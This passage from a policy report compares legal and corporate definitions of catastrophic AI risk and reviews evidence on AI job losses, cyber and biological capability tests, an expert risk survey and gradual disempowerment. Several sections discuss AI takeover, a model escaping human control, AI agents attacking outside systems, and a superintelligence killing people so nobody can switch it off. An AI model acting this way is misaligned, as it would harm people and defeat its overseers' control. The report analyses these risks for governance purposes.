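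About seven weeks later, Obernolte's next bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), reversed most of this. The bill, H.R. 9925, is dated July 22 and restores "single incident", material contribution, all three exclusions and the rule on share value. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) also describes the required harm as occurring "in a single incident", so the phrase looks deliberate. The bill keeps the "not publicly available" wording and adds "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons. In September 2026, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

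| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Property loss or damage | Must it be one incident? | Does helping human hackers count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | "Mass casualties", no number | $500 million or more, except for weapons | No | Yes, for precise instructions to attack critical infrastructure |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | Yes |
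| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | No |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | Yes, for non-public help with a cyber weapon |

### Four scenarios under SB 53

The layoffs in scenario A meet almost none of the definition's requirements. Nobody is killed or injured. Future wages are not property in the ordinary sense, because a clerk whose employer can dismiss her doesn't own next year's salary. Even if a court counted wages, the losses would come from separate decisions by thousands of employers instead of one incident. If the layoffs went on to cause thousands of suicides and overdoses, the death toll would be far above 50, but the risk would still fall outside SB 53 because laying someone off doesn't involve a weapon,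 one of the listed crimes or an escape from human control. The Great American AI Act draft also separates the two subjects, with rules on catastrophic risk in one title and provisions on layoffs and labour statistics in another.

The grid attack in scenario B is large enough to qualify, since it is a single incident and either the 60 deaths or the $2 billion would be enough. Whether SB 53 covers it depends on what "AI-assisted" means, because the law includes a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. If hackers told an AI agent to bring down the grid and then left it alone, the attack would probably qualify. It wouldn't if they used the model to find weaknesses and write code but chose the targets and approved each step themselves.

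This is an odd place to draw the line, because the attack kills the same 60 people whether or not the hackers supervise the model, and a developer would want to know about both uses. The legislature's findings even list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers that prompted the law. Perhaps the drafters wanted to avoid treating every useful programming tool as a potential catastrophe, since nearly any good coding model could help a hacker with something. The FRONTIER Act would close much of the gap. The hackers' attack would count if the model gave them help, not publicly available, with developing or releasing a cyber weapon, although the bill doesn't define "cyber weapon".

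The takeover in scenario D would probably kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, but those casualties might be spread over many incidents in many countries, and SB 53 requires them to come from a single incident. The law's list of causes is a larger obstacle. The group is directing the model, so there is human oversight. The model is obeying its users, so it isn't evading their control, and it need not have helped with any weapon on the list. If the conspirators held federal office and acted lawfully, the exclusion for lawful federal activity could apply as well. SB 53 is better suited to a takeover by the AI system itself, which would fit the third cause much more closely, provided that one incident also caused enough casualties or damage.

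The fraud in scenario F nearly meets the law's definition. The law covers theft by false pretense, the $3 billion total is three times the required amount, and "AI-run" suggests that nobody was meaningfully supervising. The remaining question is whether a million thefts of $3,000 count as a single incident. A prosecutor could argue that one model running one campaign is one incident, regardless of the number of victims. The drafting history makes that argument harder, because the legislature removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from the July text. The thefts would have fitted the July draft if one operation was behind them all. They would fit the Great American AI Act draft even if they were unrelated, as long as they resulted from frontier models acting without meaningful oversight. The FRONTIER Act would probably exclude them.

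So whether F counts depends on the phrase "single incident", while B and probably D depend on the list of causes. None of the four depends on the number 50. The engineered pandemic in C fits the definition best, provided that a frontier model gave the attackers expert-level help they couldn't have found elsewhere. Whether human extinction, in E, would qualify depends on how it happened. A slow surrender of decisions to AI systems that did what people asked would not qualify, because it would have no single incident and no listed cause.

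### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the term "systemic risk" for the risks of the most capable general-purpose models and sets no casualty threshold. The term is easy to confuse with the systemic effects that researchers such as Grey and Segerie discuss. A systemic risk under the Act must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of these models and must have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from a model's reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

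The references to fundamental rights and "society as a whole" cover harms that can't be measured in deaths or dollars. A model that made secret discrimination routine in hiring across Europe might never kill anyone, and the damage would be hard to price, but it could plausibly be a systemic risk. The takeover in D would harm fundamental rights on the largest possible scale. This broader definition is also vaguer. An engineer who asks whether a model could contribute to 51 deaths has a fairly definite question to answer, whereas the European Commission and the courts will have to settle much of what "significant impact" means.

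The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories always to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The first three resemble California's list, but the Code's description of cyber offence includes enabling attacks, so it would not exclude scenario B just because human hackers used the model as a tool. Harmful manipulation, which means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, has no counterpart in the American laws.

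Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks. The Code's suggested examples include risks to economic security and democratic processes, and risks from the concentration of power. Scenarios A and D could therefore qualify, though A is less likely to, because a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and fairly ordinary software might be enough to replace many clerks. The American and European lists largely agree on the four specified risks. The main difference is that a signatory of the Code has to consider whether an unlisted harm belongs on the list, while a California developer can ignore it.

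### The companies' own thresholds

AI developers defined catastrophic risk before legislatures did, and their definitions require much larger disasters. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, described catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The April 15, 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used nearly the same scale, defining "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The September 22, 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also referred to severe harm but gave no number of deaths.

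If "thousands" means at least 2,000, those figures are at least 40 times California's threshold for people and 200 times its threshold for money. Anthropic's causal test was also stricter. In the case of the terrorist group with its own chemist, the chatbot materially contributed to the attack, but Anthropic's 2023 wording would not have covered it if the chemist would eventually have solved the problem alone.

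OpenAI's framework of April 2025 also included a test that California's law lacks. The company would track a category of risk closely only if the potential harm was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" compared with what people could already do without the model, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The last condition is close to the distinction between disruption and irreversible loss. An engineered pandemic would meet it, but job losses spread over two years would not clearly do so, even if they caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, because a government could respond with income support. The "net new" condition is roughly equivalent to California's exclusion for publicly accessible information.

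In daily practice, these overall definitions matter less than the capability thresholds that the companies derive from them. Testers can't observe thousands of deaths in a laboratory, so they look for abilities that could lead to them. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic asked whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels" work similarly and cover several areas, including harmful manipulation, which was added in the September 2025 version. OpenAI had made the opposite decision about this risk five months earlier, when it removed persuasion from the categories tracked under its framework.

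Companies can revise these documents without a legislature's consent, and all three have done so repeatedly. SB 53 limits that freedom a little. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk as the statute defines it, and explain any material change within 30 days. They can still choose their own capability thresholds. But if a company planned only for disasters with thousands of deaths, its framework would omit smaller ones that the law covers, because the law applies to any with more than 50 casualties.

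### What a threshold of 50 people is for

Bostrom and Ćirković's example of a global catastrophe kills 10 million people, 200,000 times California's figure of 50. They considered an earthquake that killed 10,000 people, 200 times California's figure, too minor to qualify. The gap in financial losses is narrower, with their catastrophe at 10,000 times California's figure. A coach crash can kill 50 people without threatening civilization.

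Bostrom and Ćirković used their threshold to mark out a field of research, while a legislator has to decide which abilities a company must examine before anyone knows how much harm they will do. A model might, for example, be able to guide a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen. The novice might fail and hurt nobody, infect 60 people in one building, or start the pandemic in scenario C. The company's testers would see the same ability in all three cases, because the toll depends on the pathogen, the weather, the attacker's competence and the speed of the public health response. With a threshold of 10 million deaths, a developer could argue that it had nothing to report because the foreseeable outcome was only a few thousand deaths, but that argument would fail with a threshold of 50.

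A low casualty threshold also lets officials learn from smaller attacks. Attacks that hurt dozens of people are more common than those that kill millions, and some would show how a larger one might unfold.

An overly broad definition does little harm when its consequences are mild. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the three state laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A California developer that analyses a risk that turns out to be trivial loses some staff time. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same 50-person definition would also help determine when the government may suspend a model, and a mistaken suspension could cost a company billions. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the risk to be "present or impending" before such an order. It also has a separate standard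 for how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, which weighs the risk against the model's expected benefits, so a risk can meet the bill's definition of catastrophic and still be acceptable.

Differing definitions of catastrophic risk can cause confusion. A company could truthfully tell California that its model poses a catastrophic risk and tell a conference of philosophers that it doesn't, and a newspaper could make either statement seem dishonest. The figures in California's definition may also become outdated. SB 53 instructs the state's Department of Technology to recommend annual updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk. Unless the legislature changes the law, inflation will gradually lower the real value of the $1 billion threshold, while the threshold of 50 people will stay the same.

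Lowering the casualty threshold further would widen the definition only slightly. A threshold of five would bring in more small attacks, but it would still exclude the lost jobs in A and the takeover in D because the definition doesn't list their causes. To include them, legislators would have to add causes that are much harder to describe than a weapon or a theft, such as a dangerous concentration of political power, and then explain to developers how to test models for them.

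## What evidence is there for each kind of risk?

Job losses, which SB 53 leaves out, are the AI harm with the best data. Payroll companies record who works where every month, so economists can spot a change in employment soon after it starts. No AI-assisted pandemic or takeover has happened, so researchers have to rely on tests of what models can do, incidents that stopped short of disaster, and expert opinion.

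### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked employment almost in real time using anonymous records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that employ more than 26 million Americans. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by "exposure", an estimate of how far a language model could take over their tasks. Bookkeepers and receptionists rank high, and construction workers rank low.

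Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10%.

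The 19% figure doesn't mean that a fifth of young office workers lost their jobs. Total employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up most of the difference. This age group is less than a tenth of the sample, so the missing jobs amount to little more than 1% of jobs in the sample. Total employment in the sample rose by 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found no sign of economy-wide job displacement.

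The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers, both in exposed jobs and elsewhere, became less likely to leave or lose their jobs. So the person typically harmed is a graduate who never got an offer, and she won't appear in any count of layoffs. The layoffs in scenario A would instead show up in these records as a jump in departures.

The study's best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its Claude models hand a task over completely or work through it with the model. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was lower in occupations where more tasks were handed over, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations). There was no such pattern in occupations where users more often worked with the model, and employment of workers in their forties grew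 slightly faster there. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge found in textbooks and manuals, which is mostly what a new accountant has, more easily than knowledge gained on the job. Base pay followed much the same trend in more and less exposed jobs, but it leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations.

### What else could explain the gap?

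Interest rates began rising in March 2022, technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work may have made beginners harder to train. Any of these could have hurt young office workers even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested all three. They found a gap of 17.9 percentage points for young workers between the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the least exposed, and a gap of 17.8 after adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates. Dropping technology firms made little difference, and adjusting for remote work left about 15 points. Lambert and Schindler had found that remote work explains much more of the pattern, but they used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls.

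Education is a bigger problem, because adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to about 9 points. In a second sample, the gap falls from 19 points to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The adjustment is hard to interpret because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so comparing occupations by exposure partly means comparing graduates with everyone else. The unadjusted figure overstates AI's effect if the pandemic damaged students' education, while the adjusted figure understates it if AI replaces exactly what universities teach. The economists treat the two figures as the ends of a range. They also found the same divergence among occupations that employ few graduates, which is hard to explain by a decline in the quality of university education.

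The timing also makes the cause harder to identify. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, when their lead over the least exposed grew by about 13 points, and they have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the boom, but the other 17 took exposed occupations below their relative position before the pandemic, and the decline continued for more than three years after the boom had unwound. A simple return to normal is therefore unlikely, but some other long-running change could still be responsible.

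I would be most cautious about applying the payroll figures to the whole country.

The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, which is within the margin of error. The ADP payroll sample shows a gap of 13 points over the same period. ADP's clients are larger than the average American employer, and its sample overrepresents exposed occupations. If small new firms are hiring the beginners whom large firms turn away, a sample of established employers will overstate the loss.

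Other research is mixed. A June 2026 research note from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes one study, by Johnston and Makridis, that linked AI exposure to rising employment across whole sectors up to 2024. Another, by Tucker, found that exposed industries hired fewer early-career workers immediately after ChatGPT appeared, although some of that trend may have begun earlier. Both could be right, since a growing sector can still hire fewer beginners. On present evidence, AI has probably made it harder for some young Americans to get their first office job, but economists can't yet say how much harder.

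### Finished projects and lost jobs

Payroll records show the effect of AI that firms have already adopted. To see what the newest systems could do, researchers test them on paid work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

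An agent that succeeds on 41% of projects can't simply replace 41% of freelancers. The client doesn't know in advance which projects will fail, so somebody has to check all of them, and checking a building plan or an animation may take a skilled person. A freelance project also arrives with its goal settled, whereas employees spend much of their day working out what a customer wants, persuading colleagues and noticing that the original request was a mistake. And if product videos become ten times cheaper, shops that never bought one may start ordering them, which creates work for the people who supervise the agents.

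Firms can be slow to adopt even a technology that works. Automated telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, but the last human operator in the United States kept her job until the 1980s, according to Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*. AI may spread much faster, since a firm can start using a new model without laying cable. Still, the index measures what an employer could buy, and the payroll data measure what employers have done with earlier and weaker models, so neither directly predicts how many people will work in offices in 2028.

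Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that the calm in overall employment is what one should expect at first, even if AI eventually displaces most workers. He describes two phases. In the first, AI agents are better than people at some tasks but still need managers, and displaced workers move to jobs that agents can't do. The second begins when agents no longer need people within a field and are good at so many fields that displaced workers have too few left to move to. Leicht guesses that about five years might separate the phases.

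If Leicht is right, we would learn little about the second phase from several more years of healthy employment figures. His view is also hard to test, because it is consistent with both good and bad figures. He recognises this problem and wants governments and AI companies to collect much more detailed data on automation, so that people can agree beforehand on what would count as a warning. One plausible sign would be that displaced workers stop finding jobs in related occupations. The payroll study is slightly reassuring on this point, since young people's employment in less exposed jobs grew.

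### A financial crash

AI could also destroy jobs through financial trouble, without replacing workers. In February 2026 a small research firm called Citrini caused a panic in financial markets with a scenario in which AI ends most white-collar employment by 2028. The panic was better evidence of investors' anxiety than of AI's effect on employment. The finance professor Raghuram Rajan and Akhil Rajan, writing for Chicago Booth, think the scenario unfolds too fast, but they worry about how AI companies will repay their enormous debts.

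In one possible future, a few AI companies dominate and charge high prices, while displaced office workers take jobs as gardeners and waiters, pushing down wages in those jobs. In another, many companies offer similar models, AI is cheap, and lower prices help people whose incomes have fallen. Current trends point to the second, which is much better for workers. The first could end in a financial crisis, because governments facing widespread hardship would probably tax or regulate the profits that the dominant companies need to repay their loans. Lenders might also lose money in the second, because fierce competition would leave companies little profit to repay them with.

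In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, Scherer describes a similar danger but starts from the opposite view, that AI is much weaker than investors believe. The eight most valuable US companies, all heavily invested in AI, make up nearly 40% of the value of the S&P 500. Large technology companies expected to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, and they are borrowing a growing share of it. Many of the loans for data centres fall due within a few years, so there could be a crash even if AI does transform the economy, but too late for borrowers to repay on time.

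Scherer's account of the technology is out of date. He treats errors as a permanent feature of language models and cites a 2025 study in which AI slowed programmers down by 19%, but agents now complete long programming tasks and two-fifths of the index's freelance projects. His financial argument, however, requires only a mismatch between when revenue arrives and when debts are due, which could happen even if the models are excellent. The figures on concentration and spending show how much damage a crash might do, but not when one will come, and markets can stay expensive for years.

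A crash would count as disruptive under this report's definition, since economies have recovered from earlier ones. It would also make the employment data harder to interpret. If indebted technology companies laid off 200,000 people in a month, many of them would come from the occupations most exposed to AI, and economists would struggle to tell how many jobs were lost to automation and how many to the crash.

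### Tests of dangerous capability

The evidence for catastrophic risk starts with what models can do. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. It let selected organizations use the model to secure their own software. Sceptics had reason to doubt the announcement, since calling a model too dangerous to release also helps to promote it.

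In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws, or turn them into working attacks. This ability was about seven months ahead of the previous trend. Epoch AI couldn't tell whether Mythos was much more useful in practice for finding flaws. Better exploitation is dangerous on its own because many organizations take months to repair widely known flaws, so an attacker could harm a hospital with old software without discovering a new one.

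"Seven months ahead of trend" also means that models would probably have reached the same level by about November 2026, so the dispute is partly about whether the world lost half a year of preparation. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. In October, Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that models anyone can download trail the leading models in cyber abilities by about six to seven months. If the lag holds, a company's restrictions on its own model delay wider access to an ability by only months.

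None of this measures the probability of the grid attack in scenario B. The attackers would also need a way into the utility's network and an understanding of its equipment, and the utility's engineers can use the same models to find weaknesses first. AI agents attacked outside systems on several occasions in 2026, which proves something tests can't, that such behaviour can occur outside a simulation. But companies discover and disclose these incidents unevenly, so counting them gives a poor estimate of how often they happen.

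Evidence about biology is less direct, because it would be irresponsible to test whether a novice with a chatbot can start a pandemic. Researchers have to study harmless skills that resemble the dangerous ones. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general-purpose models can design new proteins, which usually requires specialized biology models. Laboratory tests found signs that some designs based on GPT-6.2's work attached to their intended targets, although specialized models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. UA.News (2026) reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* that about 11% of the designs succeeded.

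A success rate of 11% is useful to a laboratory that can test hundreds of designs, and the most likely use is medicine. Making a protein that sticks to a target is very far from making a virus that spreads between people. The result shows that general models are acquiring biological skills that once required specialist tools, but not whether an attacker could overcome the practical obstacles that Barak emphasizes.

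Suppose a test proved that a model makes one difficult step in an attack five times as likely to succeed, and that nothing else changed. The whole attack would then be five times as likely to succeed, but its chance of success could have risen from one in a million to five in a million, or from one in a thousand to five in a thousand. The test can't show which, although a government would treat the two cases very differently.

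### What 272 experts expected

The only way to get a probability for these risks is to ask people to estimate it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to compare AI risks with each other. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's figures and reasons, and revise their answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025.

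The panel had 272 members from 37 countries. Members needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The organizers found them through their own database, colleagues' recommendations, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. The team could track invitations to 826 people, of whom 163 took part. In all, 214 panel members finished every round. About 79% came from North America or Europe, and 45% worked at universities. Only nine reported working for a frontier AI company.

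The panel considered 24 categories of risk. Experts rated only the categories in which they claimed expertise. For example, 120 people claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities, 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, and 66 in inequality and unemployment. For each category, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or a global collapse of democracy. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks ("business as usual") and once assuming they add cost-effective ones ("pragmatic mitigations"). They also rated which groups and industries were most vulnerable and who was responsible for acting.

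| Category | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics between developers | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |
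| Inequality and unemployment | More than 10% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | More than 10% | 12% |

The first five categories had the highest average severity, at 3.44 to 3.49 on a scale where 3 is "substantial" and 4 is "severe". These differences are too small, and the intervals overlap too much, to support a firm ranking. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 categories had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and with mitigations every category still had at least a 5% chance. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) points out that these probabilities can't be added up, because one disaster could belong to several categories.

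With mitigations in place, inequality and unemployment look almost as likely to be catastrophic as weapons and cyberattacks, at 11% against 12%. These figures don't show that mass unemployment is about as likely as a million deaths, because the employment category also covers growing inequality and worse working conditions. More importantly, experts could rate harms in this category as catastrophic based on financial losses alone. One panel member noted that a million software engineers each losing a $100,000 salary for a year would be enough, even if society as a whole was flourishing.

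The scale classes a financial loss of $100 billion or more as "economic collapse", though that is only about a third of 1% of what the US economy produces in a year. Scenario A meets this threshold, with $350 billion a year in lost pay. The grid attack in B ($2 billion) and the fraud in F ($3 billion) reach only "severe". The lasting takeover in D counts as catastrophic because the scale includes "authoritarian lock-in". These results are nearly the opposite of those under SB 53, which covers some versions of B and excludes A and probably D.

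Some experts seem to have added up small losses as well. One wrote that AI scams already exceed a catastrophic threshold of "$20b per year", presumably $100 billion divided by five years. For that expert, a catastrophe had effectively begun without any single event. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks may likewise include years of expensive hacking as well as engineered pandemics, and the published average doesn't separate them.

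### How far the experts disagreed

The experts disagree more widely than the intervals in the table suggest. The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but the average itself can be far from every expert's estimate. For example, if 80 experts thought the chance of catastrophe was 5% and 20 thought it was 85%, the average would be 21%.

Saeri and colleagues report that most of the panel's typical severity scores clustered around "substantial", but members disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no historical precedent, such as misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization. On misalignment, some members expected systems capable of sustained attacks on infrastructure by 2030, while others thought that AI had no goals of its own and that the whole risk was implausible. They still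 disagreed after three rounds of reading each other's arguments.

The panel agreed more about who is vulnerable and who should act. Its members usually rated AI users and the general public as highly vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments. However, when all 272 members chose their three greatest concerns, only 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

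There are good reasons to think the probabilities are too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and each respondent rated the dangers they had chosen to study. In earlier long-range forecasting research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with strong track records did. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but one tournament set the threshold for a catastrophe at about 800 million deaths instead of one million. The stricter definition explains some of the gap between the survey and tournament estimates, though nobody knows how much.

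The answers may also be out of date. The panel finished in November 2025, when the best agent on the Remote Labor Index had scored only 2.5% and Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos Preview. The experts might have raised their estimates for both unemployment and cyberattacks if they had seen the later results from the index and from Mythos Preview.

### How quickly each estimate can be corrected

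Economists can soon tell if they have overestimated job losses from AI, because new payroll figures covering millions of people come out every month, and critics can check those figures against government surveys. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what caused the changes in employment. Better comparisons, such as those between similar firms that adopted AI at different times, could reduce it, although the firms that adopt first may have been planning to shrink anyway.

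Forecasts of catastrophe improve much more slowly. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year if the risk is constant. The chance of no catastrophe in the first year would then be more than 95%, and higher still if the true risk were a tenth as large. A 2026 without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence for one estimate over the other. Even if the experts were exactly right, there would be a 79% chance of no catastrophe in all five years.

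Capability tests can correct the forecasts sooner, but only in part. If a model reliably fails to exploit software flaws, that is weak evidence of safety, because a better-designed test might reveal the ability or a newer model might have it. If it succeeds, we know it has the ability, but not how many people would use it to attack or how well their targets would defend themselves. These uncertainties are easiest to study in cybersecurity, because attacks are common enough to leave records of losses and repairs. For an engineered pandemic, researchers can measure some of the steps, but they have no record of complete attempts with AI from which to learn how often they succeed.

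## Can gradual disruption add up to a catastrophe?

Payroll data, capability tests and expert surveys mostly measure one kind of AI risk at a time, so they could miss a danger that comes from several harms together. Layoffs, fraud and surveillance might weaken a society so much that it is destroyed by a shock it would once have survived. People might also lose their say over governments and companies gradually, without any shock.

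### Small harms and a trigger

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is the chance of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Her example is Bostrom's thought experiment in which a superintelligent system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might kill everyone so that nobody can switch it off. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

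The accumulative route starts with a small failure, such as a fault in a trading program. The effects spread through connected systems and amplify one another, for instance when one AI system builds on another's errors. Eventually society reaches a tipping point, where even a modest disturbance can cause sudden, drastic change. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

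She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Companies have resisted the taxes needed for an adequate basic income. Convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and people censor themselves in case somebody is watching. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust the information they receive, governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

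The scenario is a poor test of the hypothesis because its trigger, simultaneous blackouts on three continents, could kill a great many people even in a healthy society. Testing whether the earlier harms matter would require comparing the same attack on two societies, one with trusted institutions and household savings and one without. If both eventually recovered, the accumulated harms would have made the disaster worse but not existential.

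Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, provide a way to think about that comparison:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

A hazard is an external source of harm, such as a major earthquake. A vulnerability is a weakness in society, such as buildings that would fall down in an earthquake. Exposure is the extent to which the two meet, so those buildings are exposed if they stand in an earthquake zone. These quantities have no agreed units, so the formula can't produce a number, but it does show that a government can reduce a risk without changing the hazard. Spare transformers and hospital generators would save lives in the grid attack of scenario B even if no AI company changed its model. The exception is a hazard so extreme that no amount of resilience would help.

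Liu and colleagues also explain how job losses could contribute indirectly to a catastrophe. Unemployment from automation might increase public anxiety and distrust, which could lead to rushed regulation or damage international cooperation. Governments would then be worse at handling other dangers, including engineered pathogens. The layoffs in scenario A could therefore make the pandemic in scenario C deadlier, even if the two were otherwise unrelated.

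A historian might object that humanity has survived the collapse of many civilizations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a crisis to spread, but a weaker reason to expect permanent damage. The world recovered from COVID-19, partly because the same connections helped distribute vaccines.

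### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to catastrophe that needs neither a trigger nor a collapse. In this scenario, basic services keep running and the economy may boom while people lose their influence over it.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why institutions serve people at all. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another is that institutions depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The researchers think this dependence may matter even more than elections, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

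In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Most consumers get their money by working. If AI did the work instead, much of that income would go elsewhere, and firms would have less reason to make what former workers want.

Governments would change for similar reasons. A government that depends on its workers' taxes benefits from educating them and keeping them productive. A ruler who relies on human police and soldiers has to worry that they will refuse an order or join a coup. AI could weaken both constraints by producing the wealth and doing the policing.

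The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology however much it hurt people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered later models' training data, and some unrelated models could then reproduce the personality with little prompting. Sydney did little harm, and it spread largely because people found it entertaining, so it is weak evidence that culture could escape human influence.

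*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, distinguishes the disempowerment of individual users in particular situations from permanent, society-wide disempowerment. It also suggests how the first could lead to the second. Teams of people and AI might produce work that doesn't reflect human values but still outcompetes work by people alone. Such work would then make up more and more of the economy and culture.

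These changes can reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which may bring them more freedom to replace people. Remedies can also backfire. A government that taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income would prevent poverty, but it would no longer need revenue from its citizens, who would now rely on it for their living.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain prosperous but influence a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials until many can't afford necessities, which could end in extinction. Neither outcome requires an AI system to seek power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that because humanity has no central authority that could be overthrown, it may lose control through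 many local decisions to delegate, often for good reasons. A hospital might let AI schedule its nurses, and a minister might let AI draft a bill.

### From five million layoffs to lost political influence

We can test this argument on Scenario A. The layoffs would lead to a permanent loss of political influence only if all of the following happened.

| Step | Support as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
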